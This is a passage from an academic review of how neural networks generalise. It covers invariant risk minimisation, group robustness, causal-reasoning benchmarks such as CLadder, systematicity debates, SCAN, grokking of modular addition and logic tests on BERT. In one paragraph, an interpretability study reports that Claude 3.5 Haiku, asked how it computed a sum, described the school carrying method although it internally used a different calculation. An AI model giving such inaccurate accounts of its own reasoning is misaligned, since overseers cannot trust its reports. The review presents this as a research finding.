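Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, Arjovsky and colleagues fix w at the number 1 and minimise

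Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets how heavily the method penalises a non-zero derivative.

One can check by hand that this works in the example. For a prediction aX₁ + bX₂ and squared error, the derivative is zero when

s·(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

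The equation can hold for both s = 10 and s = 20 only if the bracket and b² are each zero. Then b is 0, and a is 0 or 1. Always predicting zero has twice the error of using X₁ as the prediction, so minimising the ordinary loss gives a = 1. Two environments are therefore enough to eliminate X₂, even though it is the better predictor in both.

Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time. Its colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but 10% of the time in the test. A rule based on colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test. In the test, a model trained in the ordinary way scored about 17% and a model trained with IRM scored about 67%, not far below the 75% that a rule based on shape would score.

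In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show how much this success depends on the number of environments. They consider data with some invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and dₑ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. If the observed inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than dₑ environments. With dₑ or fewer, its solution relies on environmental features, even with unlimited data from each environment.

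An invented example shows why. Suppose we measure the amount of grass and of blue sky in each picture. Cows average +3 for grass and +1 for sky in one country, but +1 and +3 in another. For camels, the averages are the negatives of these, and pictures vary equally around every average. The sum of the two measurements then averages +4 for cows and −4 for camels in both countries, so by IRM's criterion it is as good as a truly invariant feature. A third country where cows average +2 for grass and 0 for sky would show that the sum is not invariant, since it would average +2 there. But real photographs have far more than two background features, and few datasets have as many environments as features.

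Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear data is more discouraging. They construct a predictor that nearly minimises IRM's penalised loss and behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training distribution. In a sufficiently different environment, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained model on nearly all inputs, and if the environmental correlations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. This proves that the IRM loss does not exclude bad solutions. Gradient descent may not find one, but anyone who claims that IRM is robust under large shifts needs a reason to think it won't.

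### Using the exceptions

Another remedy requires someone to identify the spurious cue and label it in the training data. Group distributionally robust optimisation divides the examples into groups, such as the four combinations of animal and background, and minimises the loss of the worst group:

min over θ of [max over groups g of E(ℓ(Z, θ) | Z is in g)].

During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss. In the earlier example of blurred photographs, a rule based on the background misclassifies every cow on sand, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The robust method therefore selects the rule based on shape, which is right 90% of the time in all four groups.

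Sagawa and colleagues introduced the Waterbirds images to test this method. With a heavy penalty on large weights, the method raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 21.3% to 84.6%. The penalty matters because a large network can otherwise memorise every training image, leaving almost no training loss in any group for the method to correct.

The choice of groups matters just as much. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, minimising the worst group's loss amounts to minimising some weighted average of the groups' losses. If the groups are two countries where 80% and 90% of cows stand on grass, every weighted mixture has between 80% and 90% of its cows on grass, so the background remains useful for recognising cows. If the groups separate cows on grass from cows on sand, a mixture can give both equal weight, and the background is no longer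 useful.

In 2022 Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson published a method that needs much less computation. They train a network normally, then retrain only its last layer on a small dataset in which every combination of label and spurious cue is equally common. This takes minutes because the last layer only computes weighted sums of features. On Waterbirds, the method raised accuracy on the worst combination to about 93%. The network must therefore have learned features of the birds, although its original last layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that simplicity bias stops networks from learning more complex features. But retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers never computed.

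Both methods need examples that break the correlation. Somebody has to find these examples for photographs, but a program can generate them for formal logic. For instance, it can produce equal numbers of valid and invalid formulas of every length, so that length no longer predicts validity. Balancing the data in this way removes the cues that the programmer thinks of, but no others.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

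In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the researchers who proposed IRM, tested whether specialised methods outperform ordinary training. They built DomainBed, a collection of image datasets that each contain several environments, and gave all methods the same kind of network and the same effort in choosing settings. No method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Earlier papers had reported larger gains, apparently in part because they compared new methods with poorly tuned older ones.

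Later comparisons broadly agree. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites two, from 2021 and 2023, to support the view that no method consistently beats ordinary training on the standard benchmarks. In the 2023 comparison, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that the methods helped with some kinds of shift, including spurious correlations, but not with others. This fits the successes on Waterbirds. Methods that use labelled exceptions to a known correlation can remove it, whereas most of the methods in DomainBed are given only the environment each picture comes from.

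### Accuracy on the line

A 2021 comparison by John Miller and colleagues suggested that ordinary training might also be enough. They measured the accuracy of many models on their training distribution and on a shifted one. The results lay close to a rising straight line on suitably rescaled axes, a pattern they called "accuracy on the line". A model that relies more on a spurious cue should gain accuracy on the training distribution and lose it elsewhere, which would produce a falling line. Many researchers took the rarity of falling lines as evidence that harmful correlations are rare in practice.

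Average accuracy can hide such losses. Suppose 80% of the shifted pictures show cows on grass and 20% show cows on sand. An older model gets 90% of the grass pictures and 40% of the sand pictures right, while a newer one gets 95% and 30%. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, although the newer model does worse on sand.

Salaudeen and colleagues searched for groups of this kind with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which shifted test examples each model got right. They then used gradient descent to select a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on the training distribution. They measured the final correlation on models not used in the selection.

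In photographs from an automatic wildlife camera, the correlation was 0.89 over all the test images but −0.77 in a subset of about 1,000, or 16%. This subset included infrared images and partly hidden animals, while the other pictures tended to show animals in the centre of the frame in daylight, like the training pictures. In chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 images, or 77%. But among sketches of objects, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

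The 77% figure is easy to misread because a model's accuracy on a set of images is an average. Removing the images on which better models have the greatest advantage lowers the correlation for the rest. Better models may do worse on only a minority of the 55,000 images and about equally well on the others. The correlation of −0.60 measures how closely the models follow the falling trend, not how much accuracy they lose. Wrong labels could also contribute to the negative correlation, since a better model's predictions will differ from them more often.

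Two findings nevertheless suggest that much of the effect is real. The images that models most often got wrong did not show the falling trend, so the method does not simply select difficult cases. The chest X-ray subset also had a medical pattern, as conditions affecting the lining of the lungs were more common in it than in the full set. Even so, Salaudeen and colleagues moderated their main claim. They first wrote that accuracy on the line is often an artefact of combining different kinds of examples, but in the published NeurIPS version they write that it "can be" one.

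Models that are more accurate on the training distribution are sometimes less accurate elsewhere, even when no one has selected the examples. In 2023 Teney, Lin and colleagues reported this for several real-world datasets, using a more varied collection of models than earlier studies. Average accuracy on the training distribution is often a good guide to average accuracy elsewhere, but a poor guide to accuracy on a particular group of inputs.

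### Whether passive data can teach causes

Most AI systems learn passively, from records that other people have collected. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that purely observational records cannot answer every question about interventions without further assumptions. A 2024 proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind makes this limit more serious. They showed that an agent that makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment, in the sense that one can reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions.

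The two lamps illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose an agent bets on whether green is on, and someone tells it that they will hold red on with probability q and otherwise force green off. If holding red on makes green light up with probability p, then green is on with probability q·p, and a perfect agent bets on green only when q·p is at least 1/2. An observer varies q and sees the agent start betting on green at q = 0.625. Since 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, the agent must be acting on p = 0.8, which is correct only for the first mechanism. For the other two, p is 0.5, and a perfect agent does not bet on green for any q below 1.

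Together with the hierarchy theorem, this means that an agent that has only watched the lamps, and has no helpful assumptions, cannot be robust to people interfering with them. However, Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decisions do not affect the rest of its environment and that the agent knows which intervention has occurred. They also require the agent to decide well under many interventions, so a system can handle a narrower range of changes with less causal knowledge. The theorem shows that a causal model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent stores the model explicitly.

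Language models seem to be a counterexample, because they learn from fixed text but answer many causal questions correctly. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Matej Zečević and colleagues conjectured that the models recite causal facts stated in that text, such as that altitude affects temperature. In their account, these statements correlate with the questions people ask, so a model can learn the correlations between words and recite the facts without any ability to infer causes from data.

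One can reply that text is not purely observational data about the world. Suppose an engineer writes that she held red on for ten minutes and green came on in eight of them. Reading her note is passive, but the note reports an intervention, and it favours the first mechanism over the other two. Scientific papers, repair manuals and discussions of failed computer programs contain many such reports. People also learn most of their causal knowledge from others; for example, few people who know that smoking causes cancer have run an experiment to test it.

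Andrew Lampinen and colleagues supported this reply with experiments in 2023. They trained agents to imitate recorded experts who first experimented and then used what they had found. In new situations, the agents could run their own experiments and discover causal links that were absent from their training data. Agents can therefore learn a strategy for finding causes from passive data, at least when the data include examples of experts using one. This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because the agents intervene when they use the strategy.

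The reply seems to defeat any argument that learning from text prevents language models from learning causal facts. It does not show that they can deduce answers to new causal questions from stated premises. Researchers have to test that ability.

### Causal questions put to language models

The best-known test is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. A program chooses a causal graph, some probabilities and a type of question from any of Pearl's three levels. It then puts the problem into words and calculates the correct answer, which is always yes or no. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues used this program to generate 9,866 questions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 55.5% of them correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly when it could reason first.

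These scores look less impressive beside the 87% scored by a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees. Clarke and colleagues gave it only surface features, such as the length of the question, the presence of certain words, and a few of the probabilities. To answer many questions about the effect of a treatment, one only has to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the wording is "increase" or "decrease".

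Clarke and colleagues think leading models most likely learned such patterns from the many public copies of CLadder data. They tested this by removing the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions. Formal causal reasoning cannot establish a unique answer without these, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they instead removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

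This is good evidence that a high CLadder score does not prove formal causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that the models rely on memorised patterns. A model that is not given the graph can reasonably assume the simplest one, which leads to the correct answer for many questions. If it is not given the probabilities, general knowledge can still help, because many of the program's everyday stories have effects in a predictable direction.

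Some detailed results also count against this explanation. In one type of question, the correct answer depends only on whether the wording contains a negation. The random forest got all of these right, but GPT-5.6 Sol, even with reasoning, got only 69.7% right. If it had learned the program's patterns, it should have learned this one first. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 76.3% to 91.7%, which is hard to explain if the model was using surface patterns it could apply immediately.

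Other results support Clarke and colleagues. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in one question lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy over repeated runs from 100% to about 0%, although the word did not affect the calculation. On CounterBench, another set of counterfactual questions, which uses abstract names, all the commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. The models had to reply with a single word, which could partly explain why such different models all scored so close to chance. The test needs repeating with other formats.

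Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping the program that generates a test private, or at least comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the public data. More problems like the drug example, in which association and intervention give opposite answers, would also help. If such a problem includes separate survival rates for patients with and without the symptom, a correct calculation shows that the drug does harm, while a model that only compares 74% with 32% will recommend it.

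## Whether a network can learn a rule

A model can score well on causal questions without anyone knowing whether it calculates its answers. The same doubt arises with any rule and involves three questions: whether a network can represent the rule, whether training will find it, and how anyone could know that it has. A network can represent a rule if some setting of its parameters gives the right answer on every input, but training may never reach such a setting. György and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers failed to learn simple reasoning problems they could represent.

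### The systematicity argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot explain how people think. Their argument, as Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, present it, has four premises:

1. Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".
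2. This is not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A symbolic system explains it. Such a system represents the first sentence as I(a, b, c), which contains a symbol for introducing and one for each person. A system that has these parts can also build I(b, c, a).
4. A neural network does not explain it. Nothing about networks in general requires one that represents the first sentence to have a separate part for Ann, so it could represent one sentence and not the other.

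Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network at best describes how the brain implements a symbolic system. They also applied their argument to inference. From I(a, b, c), meaning "a introduced Bill to Claire", a symbolic system can infer "someone introduced Bill to Claire" by replacing the symbol a, and this works whoever a is.

The argument is about explanation, so good performance by a network does not refute it. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list handles this language perfectly and is probably the most efficient way to store it. But a list could just as easily contain only three of the sentences, so it does not explain why every speaker knows all four.

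Some critics of the third premise argue that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, since one can write a symbolic grammar in which the symbol a may only come first. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that such a grammar needs an extra restriction, whereas a systematic grammar is the default. Other critics deny that people are as systematic as the first premise claims.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, responded to the fourth premise. He agreed that networks do not get systematicity for free, but described a kind of network that has it. It represents each role in a sentence by one list of numbers and each person by another, and combines them with the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. For example, let the role of seer be (1, 1), the role of seen (1, −1), Ann (3, 1) and Bill (1, 2). "Ann saw Bill" is then

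seer ⊗ Ann + seen ⊗ Bill = [3 1; 3 1] + [1 2; −1 −2] = [4 3; 2 −1],

where the semicolon separates the two rows of a table. None of the four numbers stands for Ann alone. But adding the rows and halving the result gives (3, 1), so the seer is Ann, and subtracting the second row from the first and halving gives (1, 2), so Bill is the one seen. "Bill saw Ann" is [4 3; −2 1], and the same two operations read it correctly.

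Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that Ann is not part of such a table, since someone has to extract her from it, and that a network need not use this scheme. These objections matter if the aim is to explain human minds. For formal logical claims, a network only has to treat every sentence of a given form correctly, and Smolensky's construction shows that suitable networks can represent rules of this kind.

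### Deduction over written symbols

In *Natural Deduction in Connectionist Systems* (1994), the philosopher William Bechtel gives a different reply. He accepts that systematicity comes from symbols with a grammatical structure, but holds that these symbols can be outside the mind, in speech and writing. Someone who multiplies 343 by 822 on paper only has to recognise simple problems such as 2 × 3, write down each result and go on to the next problem. Similarly, a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, consists of a finite device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Bechtel suggests that the mind may need to contain only the finite device.

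Bechtel had noticed that his logic students often confused modus ponens with the invalid inference from "if p then q" and q to p, and needed considerable practice to tell them apart. He therefore considered deduction a learned ability to recognise patterns, and trained small networks to test this. One network received the premises of a proof, the desired conclusion and all the correct lines so far, and had to produce the next line. Bechtel used 14 patterns of proof, three orders of the premises and all 24 ways of assigning the letters A, B, C and D, which gave 1,008 proofs. After training on 756 of these, the network got 767 of the 936 steps in the other proofs right, or 81.9%. He then trained a larger network on an expanded set of proofs, in which negations replaced some of the letters. This network got 78.6% of the steps right in proofs that combined familiar inferences in new patterns.

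These results are far better than guessing, but at 81.9% accuracy per step, a three-step proof would be entirely correct only about 55% of the time if the errors were independent. The first network's mistakes also depended on logically irrelevant details. In four of the patterns, it often failed to infer q when q was the letter D, but never when the premises came in one particular order. Bechtel thinks the consistency of such errors suggests that the network had learned patterns of inference, some of them wrongly. But a system that had learned to infer q from "p or q" and "not p" would do so for any letter and any order, and Bechtel doubts that the network could handle a fifth letter.

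An earlier version of the experiment shows how hard it is to know what a network has learned. The philosopher John Nolt found that three principles, based only on the positions of statements, could solve all its problems. Bechtel then varied the order of the premises, which made Nolt's principles useless. He thinks it unlikely that the later network relied on other cues, but he did not analyse its weights to check.

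### What a transformer can compute

Bechtel's distinction between a finite device and external symbols also applies to transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Within a layer, all positions collect information from other positions at the same time. The number of sequential steps is therefore fixed, but some problems seem to need more of them as they get longer.

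Computer scientists study this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest chain of gates. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that circuits of fixed depth can compute everything that a fixed-depth transformer can. These circuits may use gates that count how many of their inputs are 1, and their number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input length. They assumed that the transformer stores its numbers with limited precision, which may grow slowly with the length of the input.

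Circuits of this kind can multiply whole numbers and tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Most computer scientists believe that these circuits cannot evaluate every logical formula from the truth values of its letters, or derive everything that follows from a list of facts and if-then rules, but nobody has proved this. Even if they are right, the limit applies only when inputs can be arbitrarily long, so a large enough transformer could still represent the correct answer for every formula of up to 100 symbols.

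A chain of thought extends what a transformer can compute, because the model processes what it has already written before it produces the next token. To evaluate ((1 → 0) → 1) → 0, where 1 means true and 0 means false, it can replace 1 → 0 with 0, then 0 → 1 with 1, and finally 1 → 0 with 0. Each step only requires finding an innermost bracket and applying the arrow's four-row truth table, so a deeper formula needs more steps but not more layers. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a slightly modified transformer can imitate any machine with a finite memory if it writes a number of steps proportional to the input length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. These problems include evaluating formulas and applying if-then rules repeatedly.

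Here the model is the finite device and its own text is the tape. But the proofs use parameters chosen by hand, so they do not show that training would find those parameters.

### The SCAN experiments

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created a dataset called SCAN to test whether a network learns the rules of a simple language. It contains 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the correct actions. For example, "jump thrice" is paired with JUMP JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read the command one word at a time and then write the actions one at a time. The table shows the best average accuracy in each test.

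| New commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The results for "turn left" and "jump" differed because the action of turning left also occurred in other training commands, such as "walk left", so the networks could learn how it combines with other actions. The action JUMP occurred only in the one-word command "jump". Lake and Baroni measured how similarly one network represented different commands, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. "Run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, but no training command had a similarity above 0.15 to "jump".

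One objection is that the training data gave no reason to expect "jump" to behave like "walk". The two words never produce the same actions, so replacing a fragment with an equivalent one never leads to "jump twice". The command is therefore outside the data's coverage, as Chang and colleagues define it. Lake and Baroni considered this objection and added a few combinations with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3% with 8 added and 88.4% with 32. The networks generalised, but someone who knew the rule for "twice" would hardly need dozens of examples with a new verb.

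Even the successful networks made strange mistakes. One carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left". Later tests in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), which recombined only familiar words, supported the same conclusion. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, another type, did better on SCAN but also made unsystematic errors. Good SCAN results can be misleading too. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the task, so that networks had to translate actions back into commands, and found that models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed task.

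### Training on many small languages

Six years after the first SCAN experiments, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that a standard transformer can generalise systematically if it is trained to do so. In ordinary training, "jump" always has the same meaning, but in their method, meta-learning for compositionality, each training problem uses a different small language. The network sees some example sentences with their meanings and has to interpret a new sentence. Because word meanings change from one problem to the next, it cannot memorise them and has to work them out from the examples. After training, it learns each new language in context, from the examples in its input.

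The languages had four words for coloured circles and three words for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 examples of one of these languages, who then interpreted new sentences correctly 80.7% of the time. The network was correct 82.4% of the time when it chose answers at random according to their probabilities. When it chose its most probable answer, it was always correct in the best run. It had also learned to make human-like errors, because its training data included them.

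For SCAN, Lake and Baroni swapped the meanings of words during training. The error rate on new combinations with "jump" was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer after ordinary training. But the error rate was still 100% on commands that required longer sequences of actions, and also on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a dataset for translating English sentences into logical formulas.

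Lake and Baroni say they have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree, partly because successful behaviour does not explain why human minds are always systematic. This objection represents the original argument fairly, but it does not affect whether a network can learn a rule. Their experiments are more relevant. They tested the most systematic version of the network on 100 randomly generated sentences in the language used with people, trying every assignment of words to colours. The network was right under every assignment for 51 sentences, under some assignments for 24 and under none for 25.

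On one of the difficult sentences, the network was right 62% of the time when the new word meant green, but only 16% when it meant yellow. Listing the examples in random order raised these figures to 73% and 41%. Part of the problem is that the sentence can be read in two ways, and many of the answers counted as wrong fit the unintended reading. This does not explain why accuracy depends on the colour.

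Goodale and Mascarenhas also replaced the operation "repeat three times" with other numbers of repetitions. The network could learn to repeat a circle two to eight times, though less reliably for higher numbers. It could not learn to repeat a circle nine times or once. Its training problems had only included operations that produce two to eight circles. A general difficulty with long outputs could explain the failure at nine, but not the failure at one, which only requires copying the circle. They also trained a new network without any operations that produce four circles. It could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training problems had included operations that produce three and five circles.

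These harder tests show that the network had not learned the general idea of repeating something n times, but they do not show that people are more systematic, because nobody has given people the same tests. Lake and Baroni had written that their method does not automatically handle problems unlike those used in training. Their result is still important because it shows that a standard transformer can learn to use new words in familiar ways without any special symbolic parts. The limits of this ability depend on the training problems, just as an ordinary network's limits depend on its training examples.

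### A network that learned modular addition

All these experiments test a network by its answers. For modular addition, researchers have also worked out how a network calculates those answers. Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2 because the numbers start again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so that 100 + 50 is 37. They trained a single-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

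The network soon got every training pair right but still did poorly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues examined the network's parameters and found that it had learned to add by rotating points around a circle.

The network first turns each number a into the cosine and sine of w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. This places a at a certain angle on a circle. It then combines the values for a and b using

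cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and the corresponding formula for the sine. This adds the two angles. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score that is approximately a weighted sum of

cos(w(a + b − c))

over five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. Each angle is then a whole number of turns, so all five cosines are 1 and, with equal weights, the score is 5. If c is wrong, each cosine is less than 1, because 113 is prime and so k·(a + b − c) is divisible by 113 only if k or a + b − c is. The right answer therefore always has the highest score.

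A single frequency would be enough in theory, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For an answer that is 8 too low, the cosine for k = 14 is 0.998. The other four cosines are about −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42, so the total is only about 1.4. Using several frequencies makes the result much less sensitive to small errors in the network's calculations.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions considerably worse. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was making the predictions slightly worse. These results are much stronger evidence than a high score because they show that the network's answers depend on the proposed calculation.

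They also used the explanation to track what happened during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between 1,400 and about 9,400 passes, it gradually developed the trigonometric calculation, but this barely showed in its results on unseen pairs. Accuracy on those pairs rose in the next stage, when the network lost what it had memorised. Training included weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters. The trigonometric solution needs smaller parameters than memorising, so weight decay favours it. The networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar constraint. When they had enough training data, they generalised without the delay.

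Networks can solve this task in other ways. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two algorithms that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found, called "clock" (the one described above) and "pizza". In the pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so this line identifies the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) adds that a network can contain several algorithms in parallel. Correct answers alone therefore do not reveal which method a network uses. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out that even the same algorithm can take many forms inside a network.

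The trigonometric solution does not depend on transformers reading numbers as symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds a similar solution in a diffusion model (a type of network that generates images) trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

The modular addition network is good evidence that training can find a rule and that researchers can recognise it. But the network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so Nanda and colleagues could check them all. It cannot represent the number 113, and its training doesn't cover addition with a different modulus.

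### Longer inputs than in training

Ordinary addition has infinitely many possible inputs, so a rule for it has to work for numbers of any length. György and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of addition and multiplication that made considerable progress but did not reach perfect accuracy on longer numbers. In one, Sean McLeish and colleagues trained transformers on numbers with up to 20 digits, giving them extra information about each digit's place in its number. The transformers reached up to 99% accuracy when adding 100-digit numbers.

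Transformers generalise to longer inputs much more easily on some tasks than on others. In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed an explanation based on RASP, a programming language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed to describe what transformers can compute. In a RASP program, each position in the input can select others that meet a condition and collect information from them, much as in a transformer layer. Zhou and colleagues defined a version, RASP-L, that leaves out operations they considered hard to learn, such as complicated arithmetic with position numbers. They conjectured that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough to rule out simpler programs that work only on short inputs.

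For example, a simple program can copy a list of any length if no word occurs twice. It searches the original list for the word it just wrote, then writes the word that follows. But when copying "red blue red green", this program can't determine whether to write "blue" or "green" after "red". It would need to track its exact position in the list, which is hard in RASP-L. Zhou and colleagues found that transformers generalised to longer lists only when no words were repeated.

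Ordinary addition is difficult for a different reason. The sum 55555 + 44444 is 99999, but 55555 + 44445 is 100000, so changing the last digit of one number changes the first digit of the answer. A network that writes the answer from left to right has to work out all the carries before it writes anything. If it writes from right to left, each new digit depends only on one digit from each number and a carry. Zhou and colleagues used this order, added markers showing which digits belong together, and got networks to generalise well to longer numbers.

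The conjecture also explains some failures to learn rules that a transformer can represent. Transformers of fixed depth can represent the rule for whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, but Zhou and colleagues found that transformers did not generalise to longer strings unless they wrote down intermediate steps. György and colleagues cite a similar result, in which transformers imitating simple machines with a finite memory found shortcuts that worked almost perfectly on the training distribution but were not robust outside it.

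RASP-L is a useful guide to which tasks will be hard for transformers, but its designers chose its operations partly by judging what transformers learn easily. In 2024 Xinting Huang and colleagues proved a more precise version of the conjecture for an idealised learner that chooses the simplest transformer that fits the data. Gradient descent does not always find that transformer. The success that the conjecture predicts is high accuracy on longer inputs, which still allows some wrong answers.

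### Circuits for reasoning in larger models

Chang and colleagues looked for rules inside the small transformer they had trained on the two-hop task. Its third layer gave similar representations to inputs such as "Anna's mother" and "Ben's aunt" when both led to the same intermediate answer, in this case the same person. The similarity was greatest for inputs with strong evidence in the training data and absent for inputs outside the coverage. So the network had learned something like a variable, but only for cases that resembled its training data. In the harder task, where one part of the input affected the answer in two ways, the network did not form a single representation of the intermediate answer.

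Language models also use intermediate answers. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with one of California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin, so the model had not simply memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

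In the same year, Yukang Yang and colleagues studied prompts in which a model has to continue a pattern, such as repeating the first word after the second. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, they found a three-stage mechanism. Early parts of the network replace the words with abstract variables, later parts predict which variable comes next, and the last parts retrieve the word it stands for. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked, and it developed without anyone designing it. But the patterns were very short, and a mechanism that usually treats words as variables can still fail for some words.

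Evidence suggests that language models do arithmetic with a mixture of rules and approximations. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three medium-sized models add numbers by a method similar to the clock algorithm. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that such models instead rely on many rough rules, each of which makes answers in a certain range or with a certain last digit more likely. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59 by estimating the size of the sum in one part of the network and finding its last digit in another. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which suggests that a model's account of its own reasoning is poor evidence of which rule it follows.

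The best evidence that a network has learned a rule would be a proof about its parameters. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. Checking every input gives an exact result but takes a long time. Proofs based on an understanding of how the network works were much shorter, but they guaranteed a lower minimum accuracy because many small deviations from the intended calculation added up. Nobody has yet produced such a proof for the reasoning of a large language model.

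## Tests of logical reasoning in trained models

Without such proofs, most evidence about a large language model's reasoning comes from tests. Researchers give the model problems with known answers, then change the problems in ways that would affect a system that relies on a shortcut but not one that follows the rule.

### Facts, rules and a query

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested BERT on SimpleLogic, a set of problems that each consist of facts, if-then rules and a query in a fixed form of English. Suppose the facts are that Alice is kind and smart, and the rules are "if kind and smart, then happy" and "if happy, then calm". The query is whether one can prove that Alice is calm.

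A simple procedure called forward chaining solves every such problem. It finds the rules whose conditions are all proved, adds their conclusions to the list of proved facts, and repeats until nothing changes. The first round proves that Alice is happy and the second that she is calm, so this query has a depth of 2. SimpleLogic problems contain up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and have a depth of at most 6.

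BERT can represent this procedure. Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand so that its lowest layer reads the text and each later layer performs about one round of forward chaining. With these parameters, BERT solved every problem up to depth 10.

Zhang and colleagues then trained two copies of BERT in the ordinary way, each on 560,000 examples from a different generator. The "rule-first" generator draws facts and rules at random and computes what follows from them. The "label-first" generator randomly selects which adjectives should be provable, then draws facts and rules to fit. Either generator can produce any SimpleLogic problem.

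| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
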